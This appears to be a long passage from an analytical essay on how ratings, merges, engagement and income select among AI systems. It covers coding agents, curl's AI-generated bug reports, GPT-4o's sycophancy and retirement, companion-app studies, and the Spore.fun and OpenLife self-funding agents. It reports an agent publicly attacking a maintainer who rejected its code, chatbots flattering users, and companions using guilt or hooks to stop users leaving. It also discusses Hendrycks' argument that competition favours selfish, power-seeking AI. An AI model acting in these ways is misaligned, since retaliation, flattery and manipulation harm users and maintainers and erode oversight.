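*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired an earlier one. Within 30 days, 3.68 per cent of merged agent changes needed such a repair, against 2.34 per cent of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a plausible range from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is real but small, at about 13 extra repairs per thousand merges.

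The agent that wrote the code also supplied 69.6 per cent of the repairs to agent code. This saves maintainers from writing the fix, but it is a problem for anyone who counts merges, because an agent that introduces a bug and then repairs it gets two merges, while an agent that gets the code right the first time gets one.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked every line of code added to 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Agent-written and human-written lines had similar overall rates of later change, but the rate of changes that corrected a fault was 46 per cent higher for agent-written lines. Agent contributions also introduced more security weaknesses. Agent code tended to need about 6 per cent more upkeep for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's code that was merged without review. This link may not be causal, since projects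 short of reviewers are probably short of other resources too.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied whole projects instead of single changes. It compared 806 projects that had adopted Cursor, before and after adoption, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adoption was dated by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file. In the first month the adopters added three to five times as much code as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 41 per cent, and both stayed high. Further analysis suggested that these accumulated problems were slowing the projects down.

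More code brings more warnings, but complexity rose even after the researchers adjusted for the pace of work. Most of these projects were small, with a median of three contributors, and they adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, when it used much weaker models. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found similar increases in complexity with later agents, but lasting gains in speed where the agent was the project's first AI tool. Fuller written instructions for agents may limit the rise in complexity. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), it was 27 per cent in projects that had such instructions and 53 per cent in the others.

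### Who does the checking

Whether review time is an external cost depends on who launched the agent. A maintainer who assigns an issue to Copilot is its user, and she can stop using it if checking the results takes too long. If a stranger uses an agent to submit code to her project, the transaction is between the stranger and the agent's provider, and she does unpaid checking for both. Submissions she rejects also take time to review, but a count of merges excludes them.

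The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, have documented this burden in unusual detail. Most of their account concerns reports of security holes rather than pull requests, but many of the same people handle both. curl used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for a genuine report. In a talk covered by the open-source news site LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that the share of genuine reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. His slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), examine a report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* reports that seven submissions arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. curl closed its bounty scheme at the end of that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties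 program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes its explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

The invented reports then largely stopped, but the workload went up. By May, Stenberg said reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and their quality was "way higher" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *26th May 2026*). He also mentioned that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. In October, curl received about ten reports a day for a week. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer. Many describe ordinary bugs or duplicate other reports.

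Some people have urged Stenberg to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) he refuses, because the reports are typically correct and leaving real security flaws unfixed would betray curl's users. The flaws were in curl before any AI system found them, and attackers can run the same tools. The many reports therefore place a heavy burden on the maintainers, while people who have never heard of the project become safer. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, the maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js, among others, confirm that they too now get many good reports.

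Agents can also take over part of the work. At curl's request, an Anthropic service scanned the project and on 5 November sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Only one of the claimed vulnerabilities was above low severity. Stenberg (2026) notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that many came with a suggested patch, which had been rare. He began trying AI reviewers on his own pull requests in December 2025, and curl now uses them routinely.

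Pull requests have been less welcome. In *Daniel's week, October 24, 2026*, Stenberg describes a steep rise in submissions written with AI, which vary in quality. Some contributors paste in long machine-written explanations, and he suspects they don't understand the change their agent produced. curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time.

A project can gain merges and still lose time, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose reviewing a submission takes one hour, and each merge saves the maintainers three hours of their own work but later needs half an hour of repairs.

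| Per month | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 20 | 80 |
| Merges | 12 | 30 |
| Hours saved by merges | 36 | 90 |
| Hours of review | 20 | 80 |
| Hours of repairs | 6 | 15 |
| Net hours gained | +10 | −5 |

Merges have risen by 150 per cent, but the maintainers have gone from gaining ten hours a month to losing five. The agents' code is no worse once merged. The loss comes from rejected submissions, which have risen from eight to 50. With these figures, a project breaks even when it accepts 40 per cent of submissions, and this project's acceptance rate has fallen from 60 to 37.5 per cent.

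The result depends heavily on review time. If AI reviewers cut it to half an hour per submission, the project gains 35 hours a month. The table also omits the benefit to users. A fix that no maintainer would have got round to saves maintainers no time, but it still helps users.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

Refusing a submission usually takes only a maintainer's time, but in February 2026 it also brought retaliation against Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib. *12th February 2026* (Willison, 2026), drawing on Shambaugh's own account, reports that a GitHub user called crabby-rathbun offered a small speed improvement in response to an issue marked as a good first task. The submission was clearly machine-written, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which seems to have been running on the open-source agent software OpenClaw, replied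 with a link to a blog post attacking him.

The agent published a personal attack on Shambaugh, a volunteer, after he declined its code. Cyber Magazine's *MJ Rathbun* (2026) quotes the post, which called him a hypocrite, accused him of keeping AI agents out of open source and speculated that the submission had "threatened him". The post isn't evidence of the agent's state of mind, though the magazine describes it as "spiralling" after the refusal, and it doesn't show what instructions the agent's owner had given. A maintainer who expects public abuse for rejecting code has a reason to accept it, which would make merges a worse signal. One incident can't show how often this happens.

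Shambaugh said in an interview on 9 March, published in Actuarial Review's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*, that he was more excited about volunteering than before, and that working with contributors is rewarding when they are real people. Projects often set aside easy issues so that newcomers can learn on them. If an agent fixes one, the merge count rises as it would for a beginner, but the project hasn't gained a future maintainer.

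### Projects that lose their visitors

Coding agents may also hurt maintainers who never receive a machine-written submission. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models the effects of vibe coding, in which people let an agent choose and assemble open-source packages for them.

A developer in the model first pays to build a package without knowing how good it will turn out. Once she knows, she decides whether to publish it, which means further spending on documentation and upkeep. Publishing pays because some users visit the project, where they may buy a paid version, hire her or add to her reputation. When an agent installs the package, the user gets the benefit but never visits. If *v* is the share of use that goes through agents, then:

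reward per user = original reward × (1 − *v*)

With *v* at 0.7, the reward falls by 70 per cent. Agents also make new packages cheaper to build, because programmers build software largely out of other software, but in the paper's example this saves only about 12 per cent, enough to offset an 11 per cent fall in the reward. Fewer developers therefore start projects and fewer publish them. Everybody then has less to build on, which raises the cost of the next package and discourages more developers. With the paper's preferred values, its formulas give a 70 per cent fall in the number of published packages and a fall of a little over a third in the benefit to users, even counting the convenience of the agents.

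Lost income, like that of the technology vendors Citi now spends less on, is not usually an external cost. Open-source developers' lost income matters more because they collect only a tiny part of the value they create. When one of them gives up, users lose far more than the income she was missing, and no one using an agent takes that loss into account.

The best real example in the paper is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its downloads kept rising while visits to its documentation fell by about 40 per cent from early 2023, and its creator reported that revenue had fallen by nearly 80 per cent. This matches the mechanism, though Tailwind is only one business, and it depended heavily on visitors to its documentation.

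The size of the predicted collapse depends on the assumption that people who use a package through an agent bring its developer nothing. With *v* at 0.7, they would have to bring in at least 84 per cent as much as direct users to keep the number of new projects at its old level. Income that doesn't depend on visits would reduce the loss, and some of curl's developers earn it by selling support to companies. Koren and colleagues also model a case in which only professional developers use agents and everyone else still deals with projects directly. The reward then stays intact, and agents lead developers to start more projects and raise the average quality of what they publish.

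## Bonds and engagement as signals: chatbots and companions

Someone who talks to a chatbot about a quarrel or a lonely evening can't test its replies the way a maintainer can test an agent's code before merging it and having to live with the result. He can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, come back the next day or pay for another month, and the company treats all of these as evidence of how good the chatbot is.

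User ratings influence which version of a model people get. Developers train on them, and before a release they run A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Retention, the share of users who come back or renew, later affects how much a product earns and so whether its owner keeps funding it. A user's bond with a chatbot may raise both ratings and retention. It can also lead users to campaign to keep a version that its maker wants to withdraw, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

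### GPT-4o, from a bad update to retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. An update fully rolled out on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

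OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, so the ratings may not be the only cause.

The update did well in most of the checks before launch. It scored well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy, and none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

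By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had enough evidence of a problem to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback had favoured the update during the A/B test but counted against it two days after the rollout. OpenAI's explanation is that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

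OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the model back. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that only paying subscribers regained access, and that some people had grown attached to a model known for pleasing them. The April update had lasted only a few days, so these users wanted to keep GPT-4o's ordinary personality, which OpenAI considered more balanced than the update's.

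When OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o for good, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. Out of 500 million users, that would be half a million people. If the percentage counts users on free plans, who had no access to the model, it understates how many would have chosen it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some GPT-4o users were trying to make their own replacements.

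OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 despite a campaign to save it. OpenAI says that feedback from the model's defenders, who liked its warmth and conversational style, directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A trait can therefore persist in later models if enough customers ask for it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also say that the tone of a later model, GPT-5.3 Instant, reflects user feedback on problems that benchmarks don't always detect.

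### Answers that flatter

OpenAI's account leaves open whether flattery does any harm beyond being annoying. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

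In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of them got a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models do, and the others got one that did not. On a seven-point scale, the people who had talked to the flattering model ended up 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to come back to it with similar questions.

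A developer who selected models by ratings or return visits would therefore tend to choose the flattering one. This is close to a direct measurement of the negative covariance in the Price equation, except that part of the harm is an external cost, borne by people who never used the chatbot, such as the friend or sibling who doesn't get an apology. In letters to the other person, 75 per cent of participants who had received unflattering answers apologised or admitted fault, against 50 per cent of those who had received flattering ones.

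The effects were larger in the two experiments with imaginary conflicts, where the reader was plainly at fault, than in the live chats. The live chats concerned real disputes in which no one had heard both sides, and some participants may well have been right not to apologise. In all three experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, because readers often took neutral answers as approval. The results therefore don't show whether flattering advice is worse than no advice. The experiments also measured people's intentions immediately after one conversation, and intentions can fade.

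The content of the answer affected people's judgements and their willingness to make amends, but a warm tone made no difference compared with a mechanical one. This suggests that a model can be kind without agreeing with everything, which should help developers who want to satisfy GPT-4o's admirers. Labelling advice as AI-written is unlikely to protect people, though. Those who believed an AI had written the advice trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

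### What companions reply to "goodbye"

Some people become attached to ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, but companion apps sell attachment itself. Their revenue from subscriptions, extras and advertising increases with use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 11 to 23 per cent of conversations included an explicit goodbye, and long conversations were more likely to include one. A company can therefore often tell when it is about to lose a user's attention.

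The researchers had a language model chat with each of six popular apps 200 times. Each time, it said goodbye after four exchanges. Two people classified the replies. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at a reward for staying or ignored the goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
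| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's average of 37.4 per cent leaves out Flourish; with all six apps it is about 31 per cent. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and its result shows that a companion can let people leave. The audit can't show why the other apps behave as they do. Their engineers may have written such replies deliberately, training on engagement may have favoured them, or the models may be imitating the clingy characters of romantic fiction. In each case, selection by engagement would preserve such replies if they increase engagement.

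De Freitas and colleagues tested this by asking 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
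| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pleading not to be left alone | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer. Curiosity helped explain why the hint worked. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after all five replies, but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back to a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite even when the chatbot was not. A company's dashboard would count these messages as engagement, the same as messages from someone enjoying the conversation.

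In a further experiment, the tactics made people more likely to say they would quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded coercive or needy. But hinting that it had one more thing to say kept people longest, and only 4 per cent of those who replied to the hint reacted negatively. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would probably drop the coercive and needy messages and keep the hint. The experiment covered a single session with a companion that participants had not chosen, and the largest effect was less than a minute and a half. Any harm to users would have to build up over many sessions.

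### Weeks and months of use

The largest trial of longer use is a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a deliberately engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which covers compulsive use with bad consequences.

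People who used the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who typed. After an adjustment for time spent, the voice group was slightly less lonely than the text group and less dependent on the chatbot. The more engaging version may therefore have been better for the average participant, which suggests that engaging designs don't always harm users.

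That adjustment is a weakness, however. The voice led people to talk for longer, so holding time constant leaves out any harm the extra minutes did. The advantage also shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and seeing other people less than those who spent less time with it, after adjusting for where they started. The researchers did not assign time at random, so the chatbot may have caused these differences, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to it more. Across all participants, average loneliness and time with other people both fell a little over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

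Averages across all users can hide effects on a small group. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most conversations were neutral or practical. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and the heaviest users were also more likely to show signs of dependence.

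In an A/B test, a few heavy users can raise average use enough to make a new version look like a success. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 users talk to a chatbot for 10 minutes a day and the other ten for an hour. A new version leaves the 990 as they were but keeps the ten talking for six hours a day. Average use rises by 29 per cent, from 10.5 to 13.5 minutes, but the whole increase comes from ten people who may be in trouble.

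The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had already chosen to use Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who at the follow-up used chatbots more intensively, used them more for company or confided more personal things in them spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

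The links are statistically clear but small. People who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and spending one standard deviation less time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying the two gives a difference in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations by this route, which hardly anyone would notice in themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured all three at the same follow-up survey, so the same pattern would appear if people had lost touch with friends for some other reason and then turned to chatbots. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later.

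Many users say that companions relieve their loneliness, and several studies support this. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people felt less lonely because they felt heard. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews the evidence on well-being and calls it mixed, varying with who uses these systems and how. These findings are compatible, since a conversation may improve a bad evening even if a year of such evenings slightly reduces the time someone spends with friends. That reduction hardly applies to people who have no friends to see.

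AI companions aren't uniquely habit-forming either. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This result counts against the idea that companion apps are addictive by nature, though people who join a trial may differ from those who seek out a companion.

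### When a bond is a benefit

A bond isn't harmful in itself. People get comfort from pets and from characters in novels, and nobody thinks a publisher has wronged a reader who misses a character. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, both heavy and ordinary users said that ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations. If attachment is part of what customers are paying for, then retention measures something they value.

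Bonds may also affect retention less than critics suppose. The Character.AI users who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them a year later. Those who came mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to stay, although they later used chatbots more intensively.

A bond makes it painful to leave or lose the system, and the provider controls both the price and the product. De Freitas and colleagues mention that Replika users showed something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app. GPT-4o's defenders faced a similar loss. In the Price equation's two-chatbot example, the harmful chatbot stopped gaining ground once a third of its users left. Users who are attached to a chatbot may recognise that it is bad for them and stay anyway, which would let a harmful chatbot gain ground for longer. So bonds can raise user welfare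 but also make retention a worse measure of it.

### What people click and what they want

People often do things that they would not choose on reflection. In 1978 the economist Thomas Schelling described this as a contest between selves, such as the dieter who makes a resolution and the dieter who eats ice cream at midnight. Schrage, in *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?*, applies the idea to AI agents. In his example, a finance director tells an agent to flag any contract renewal that costs over 5 per cent more, then orders it at 11 p.m. to push one through. Obeying either instruction would serve her, but the agent can't obey both, and unless someone has arranged otherwise, it follows the one she is giving at the time.

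Engagement records also favour people's impulses over their plans. If someone decides in the morning to spend less time with a companion app but then talks to it until two the next morning, the company records the conversation but not the decision.

The best measurement of this gap comes from social media. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected tweets from the accounts of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. The algorithm picked tweets largely by predicting what the user would engage with, and Twitter's own experiments had already shown that it increased time on the site.

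Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations, which a single average over all tweets would have hidden. Those political tweets were also much angrier. Engagement was therefore a weak but usable proxy for what people wanted in general, but it was misleading where anger drew their attention.

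Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. It contained about as much hostility towards those opponents as before. Readers got more of what they wanted on reflection, but the people attacked in the tweets were no better off. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with millions might find some that are both welcome and civil.

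Considered preferences have problems too, since people may tell a survey what they think they ought to want. Schrage does not treat any one self as the true one. He would give more authority to instructions that a person had time to reflect on, and have the agent record each later order that contradicts them. A companion app could do this by asking new users how much time they want to spend on it and telling them when they exceed that limit, though an app paid by advertisers has little reason to do so.

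### Shadow principals

Economists call a person who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. A user naturally assumes she is her assistant's principal. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) discusses "shadow principals", other parties whose aims the assistant also serves, such as its developer, the platform that offers it, or advertisers. The developer may want her to renew her subscription, the platform may want her to stay within its services, and an advertiser may want her to buy a particular mattress.

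She usually can't tell when this happens. Commercial developers keep much of the training process secret, and a user sees only the answer, which would look the same whether the agent recommended the best mattress or the one someone paid most to promote. Someone could also influence an agent without its developer's help by planting information where it searches. Stocker and Lehr expect advertisers to move money from websites to AI developers as agents do more of people's browsing. They add that skilled users can build or adjust their own systems, which leaves everyone else more exposed.

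Their essay analyzes incentives and doesn't measure how often assistants put other interests first. An assistant can also serve several principals and still serve the user well. A developer who wants renewals has a strong reason to make the mattress advice good, because a customer with a sore back may cancel. Problems arise when the user can't judge the result or enjoys an answer that doesn't help her. In the GPT-4o update, the developer's interest in high ratings shaped the model through training, though OpenAI didn't intend this.

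Companies reply that they don't optimise for time spent. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announces reminders to take a break during long sessions. It says the company cares more about whether users got what they came for, but also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

Measuring return visits instead of time spent is an improvement in some cases. In the example of ten users who went from one hour a day to six, a count of daily visitors would not have risen, because those ten were already coming every day. But return visits are still a form of engagement, and Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people more eager to return. The measure would therefore do more to protect users from a chatbot that tries to keep them from leaving than from one that always agrees with them.

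OpenAI's conduct gives the claim some support. It withdrew an update that had done well in its A/B test, and it eventually retired GPT-4o, which some paying customers loved. Both decisions went against a user signal, but neither hurt the company much, since the update had become an embarrassment and almost everyone had stopped using GPT-4o. A harder test would be whether OpenAI would withdraw a version that raised both subscriptions and dependence, and outsiders would learn of that decision only if the company published it.

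### Families, schools and health services

Most of the harms in these studies fall on users: loneliness, dependence, poor judgement, a lost half-hour at bedtime. Other people can bear costs too. A parent may take time off work to look after a teenager who has withdrawn from everyone but a chatbot, a school counsellor may spend hours on the same case, and a clinic may treat the teenager at taxpayers' expense. A parent who pays for the subscription is partly involved in the transaction, but the school and the clinic are not.

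Cheng and colleagues measured the best-documented harm to outsiders, which is that people became less willing to apologise to someone they had quarrelled with. The study of Character.AI users adds weaker evidence of another harm. If companions reduce the time users spend with other people, the users' friends and relatives also lose company.

The most serious claims come from lawsuits. Cheng and colleagues cite a case involving ChatGPT over a teenager's suicide, as well as reports linking sycophantic AI to self-harm. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving Character.ai and Chai. A complaint states what one side hopes to prove. Even a well-documented conversation may not show whether the person would have come to harm without it, because people already in distress are among those most likely to seek out a chatbot. Fang and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots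 can sometimes help prevent suicide, so counting cases of harm among users would not show the net effect.

If a court makes a company pay a bereaved family, the company's managers have a reason to look for the problem before the next launch. But we can learn little from one verdict about how common such harm is, or about smaller harms that nobody would sue over. The research trials can't show this either, because they measure outcomes only for users. To estimate what chatbots cost or save a health service, researchers would need to compare appointments among similar people with and without access to one, and link those appointments to usage records that only the companies hold.

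## Agents that pay their own way, and the dispute over who is selecting

The companies behind chatbots and coding agents pay for the computers that run these systems and decide when to retire a system. In two recent experiments, developers gave AI agents a budget and made their continued operation depend, at least nominally, on earning money. These are the closest real cases to software whose income determines whether it keeps running.

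### Spore.fun and the price of a coin

Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched Spore.fun on 25 December 2024. Each agent there was a language model with a memory, a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. The agent issued a meme coin, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. A meme coin is a cryptocurrency with no product behind it, whose price depends on attention. An agent whose coin reached a valuation of $500,000 could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. An agent that missed the target within a set period, such as 14 days, had to shut down, and any money left went into a common fund.

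Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the experiment for four months. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced blockchain transactions and interviewed the developers twice. The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations (two, six, four and then one). By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet and a coin valued at $1.1 million.

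The coin's valuation was the only fitness signal. It is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so a billion coins that last sold for $0.0005 each count as $500,000, even if buyers have spent far less. It measures neither profit nor usefulness. Another AI account, Terminal of Truths, had already made money from attention. The researcher Andy Ayrey began it as performance art. It received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and its coin's valuation peaked at $1 billion.

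In Spore.fun, speculators put large sums into the coins of the first two offspring, Adam and Eve, almost as soon as the coins went on sale and before either agent had done much. Hu and Rong suggest that public attention can matter more to an agent's early prospects than anything in its code. Spore.fun is therefore a weak example of natural selection, since an agent's success may have had little to do with its own traits.

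Adam and Eve had identical code but soon behaved differently, because each stored its own conversations in memory. When a developer suggested that people could help design their offspring, Adam rejected the idea in a post and Eve welcomed it. Nobody had planned this difference, but Tong decided what their descendants would inherit from it by writing different rules for the two lines. Adam's descendants would compete without protection from predatory traders, while Eve's would accept people's proposals.

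People intervened a great deal in the project, despite its creed that only AI may create AI. The developers wrote the rules for when agents lived or died, and they kept a kill switch. They also tried to stop "snipers", traders and bots that bought up a new coin the moment it appeared and left little for anyone else. Their first fix spread the money over seven launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, which angered ordinary buyers. A later version abandoned any launch where the early buying looked suspicious. X also had power over the agents, because it limits how often an account can post and can suspend bots it considers manipulative.

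The people most likely to lose money were those who bought the coins. A meme coin earns nothing, so the money that early sellers take out and the agent spends on computing must come from other buyers. Hu and Rong report large gains for some traders and infer possible losses for others, but give no totals. These buyers chose to trade, so their losses are not external costs, although the researchers question whether anyone had explained the risks properly. The costs to outsiders were probably smaller. More than nine in ten of the original agent's posts were replies to other accounts, and some of those users may not have wanted them.

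### OpenLife and the $5 book

Agents that tried to sell their own work did much worse. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) covers roughly the first twelve weeks of a trial with six agents, which was still running in mid-June 2026. Two used Claude, two Gemini, one GPT and one a smaller model on a local computer. They started with a fixed balance of $600. Each call to a model reduced it, and an empty balance counted as death.

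No agent earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. On about the 79th day, an agent called sami published a collection of its essays, and six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned for itself.

Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the poor result. Online services require phone numbers and tests that keep bots out, so an agent can hardly open an account or get paid without a person's help. The agents were also much better at solving a problem someone gave them than at finding one whose solution would support them. Stronger models released since then may be better at finding such problems, but whether agents can open accounts and get paid on their own depends on what companies allow.

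People created the agents' accounts, repaired failures and added tools, often at the agents' request. The underlying software originally gave each agent text stating that it had no goals of its own and should not pursue self-preservation or power. In late April the researchers replaced that text with a description of the agents as artificial life. The number of unprompted messages from the agents then rose steeply, but the researchers made other changes too and can't separate the effects. The agents' concern with survival is therefore poor evidence that AI systems develop such a concern unaided.

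The allowance kept all six agents running, although income was supposed to decide which survived. The researchers also report no offspring, so there was no selection between agents. Each agent did change its own behaviour, like the bidders that rewrote their instructions in the laboratory. For instance, when mass posting brought little response, the agents shifted to writing that only they could produce.

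The researchers bore nearly all the cost, but outsiders also faced some risk. One agent, liv, used an access key that a stranger had emailed to it, and only afterwards looked into whether the stranger could be trusted. Nothing serious followed, but if the key had been stolen, its real owner might have received the bill. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt by the agents to seize resources or get round their containment, and they add that such a closely supervised trial can't guarantee safety.

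### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks thinks ordinary business competition is dangerous even if AI agents don't have to cover their own costs. In his example, a company lets an AI system run its advertising and checks the work carefully. After a year without mistakes it stops checking, because checks cost money. It then gives the system broader goals and access to bank accounts, and more cautious rivals fall behind. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it does better whenever an undetected offence would be profitable. Careful developers can't prevent this, since less careful ones will outcompete them.

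Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whatever its intentions. One of his examples from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke has no plan, but flukes that do this leave more descendants. Hendrycks also says that an AI system which takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often selfish in this sense. A cash machine that replaces a worker could meet the same definition. Markets may well favour this mild selfishness without producing the power-seeking agents he fears, and most of his argument depends on the first leading to the second.

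Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Evolvable AI* that the danger lies in a gradual shift from breeder settings to ecosystem settings. They point to automated searches for better prompts and models, and to agents that reward or deploy themselves. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they also argue that copying and altering an openly available model is cheap, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. They consider this closer to ecology than to farming.

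The three researchers also think the danger could arise before AI reaches superhuman intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes in its summary of their argument. Partial control can make matters worse because the variants that escape it go on to multiply, which is how bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. The researchers conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems.

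Some farm animals and crops have made a similar change, from domestic to wild. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such species, observes that domestication isn't always a one-way process, sometimes to people's great frustration, and that it can leave an organism less able to thrive in nature. So far OpenLife's agents look more like the organisms that struggle in the wild, since they couldn't support themselves even with people helping.

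### The reply that AI is domesticated

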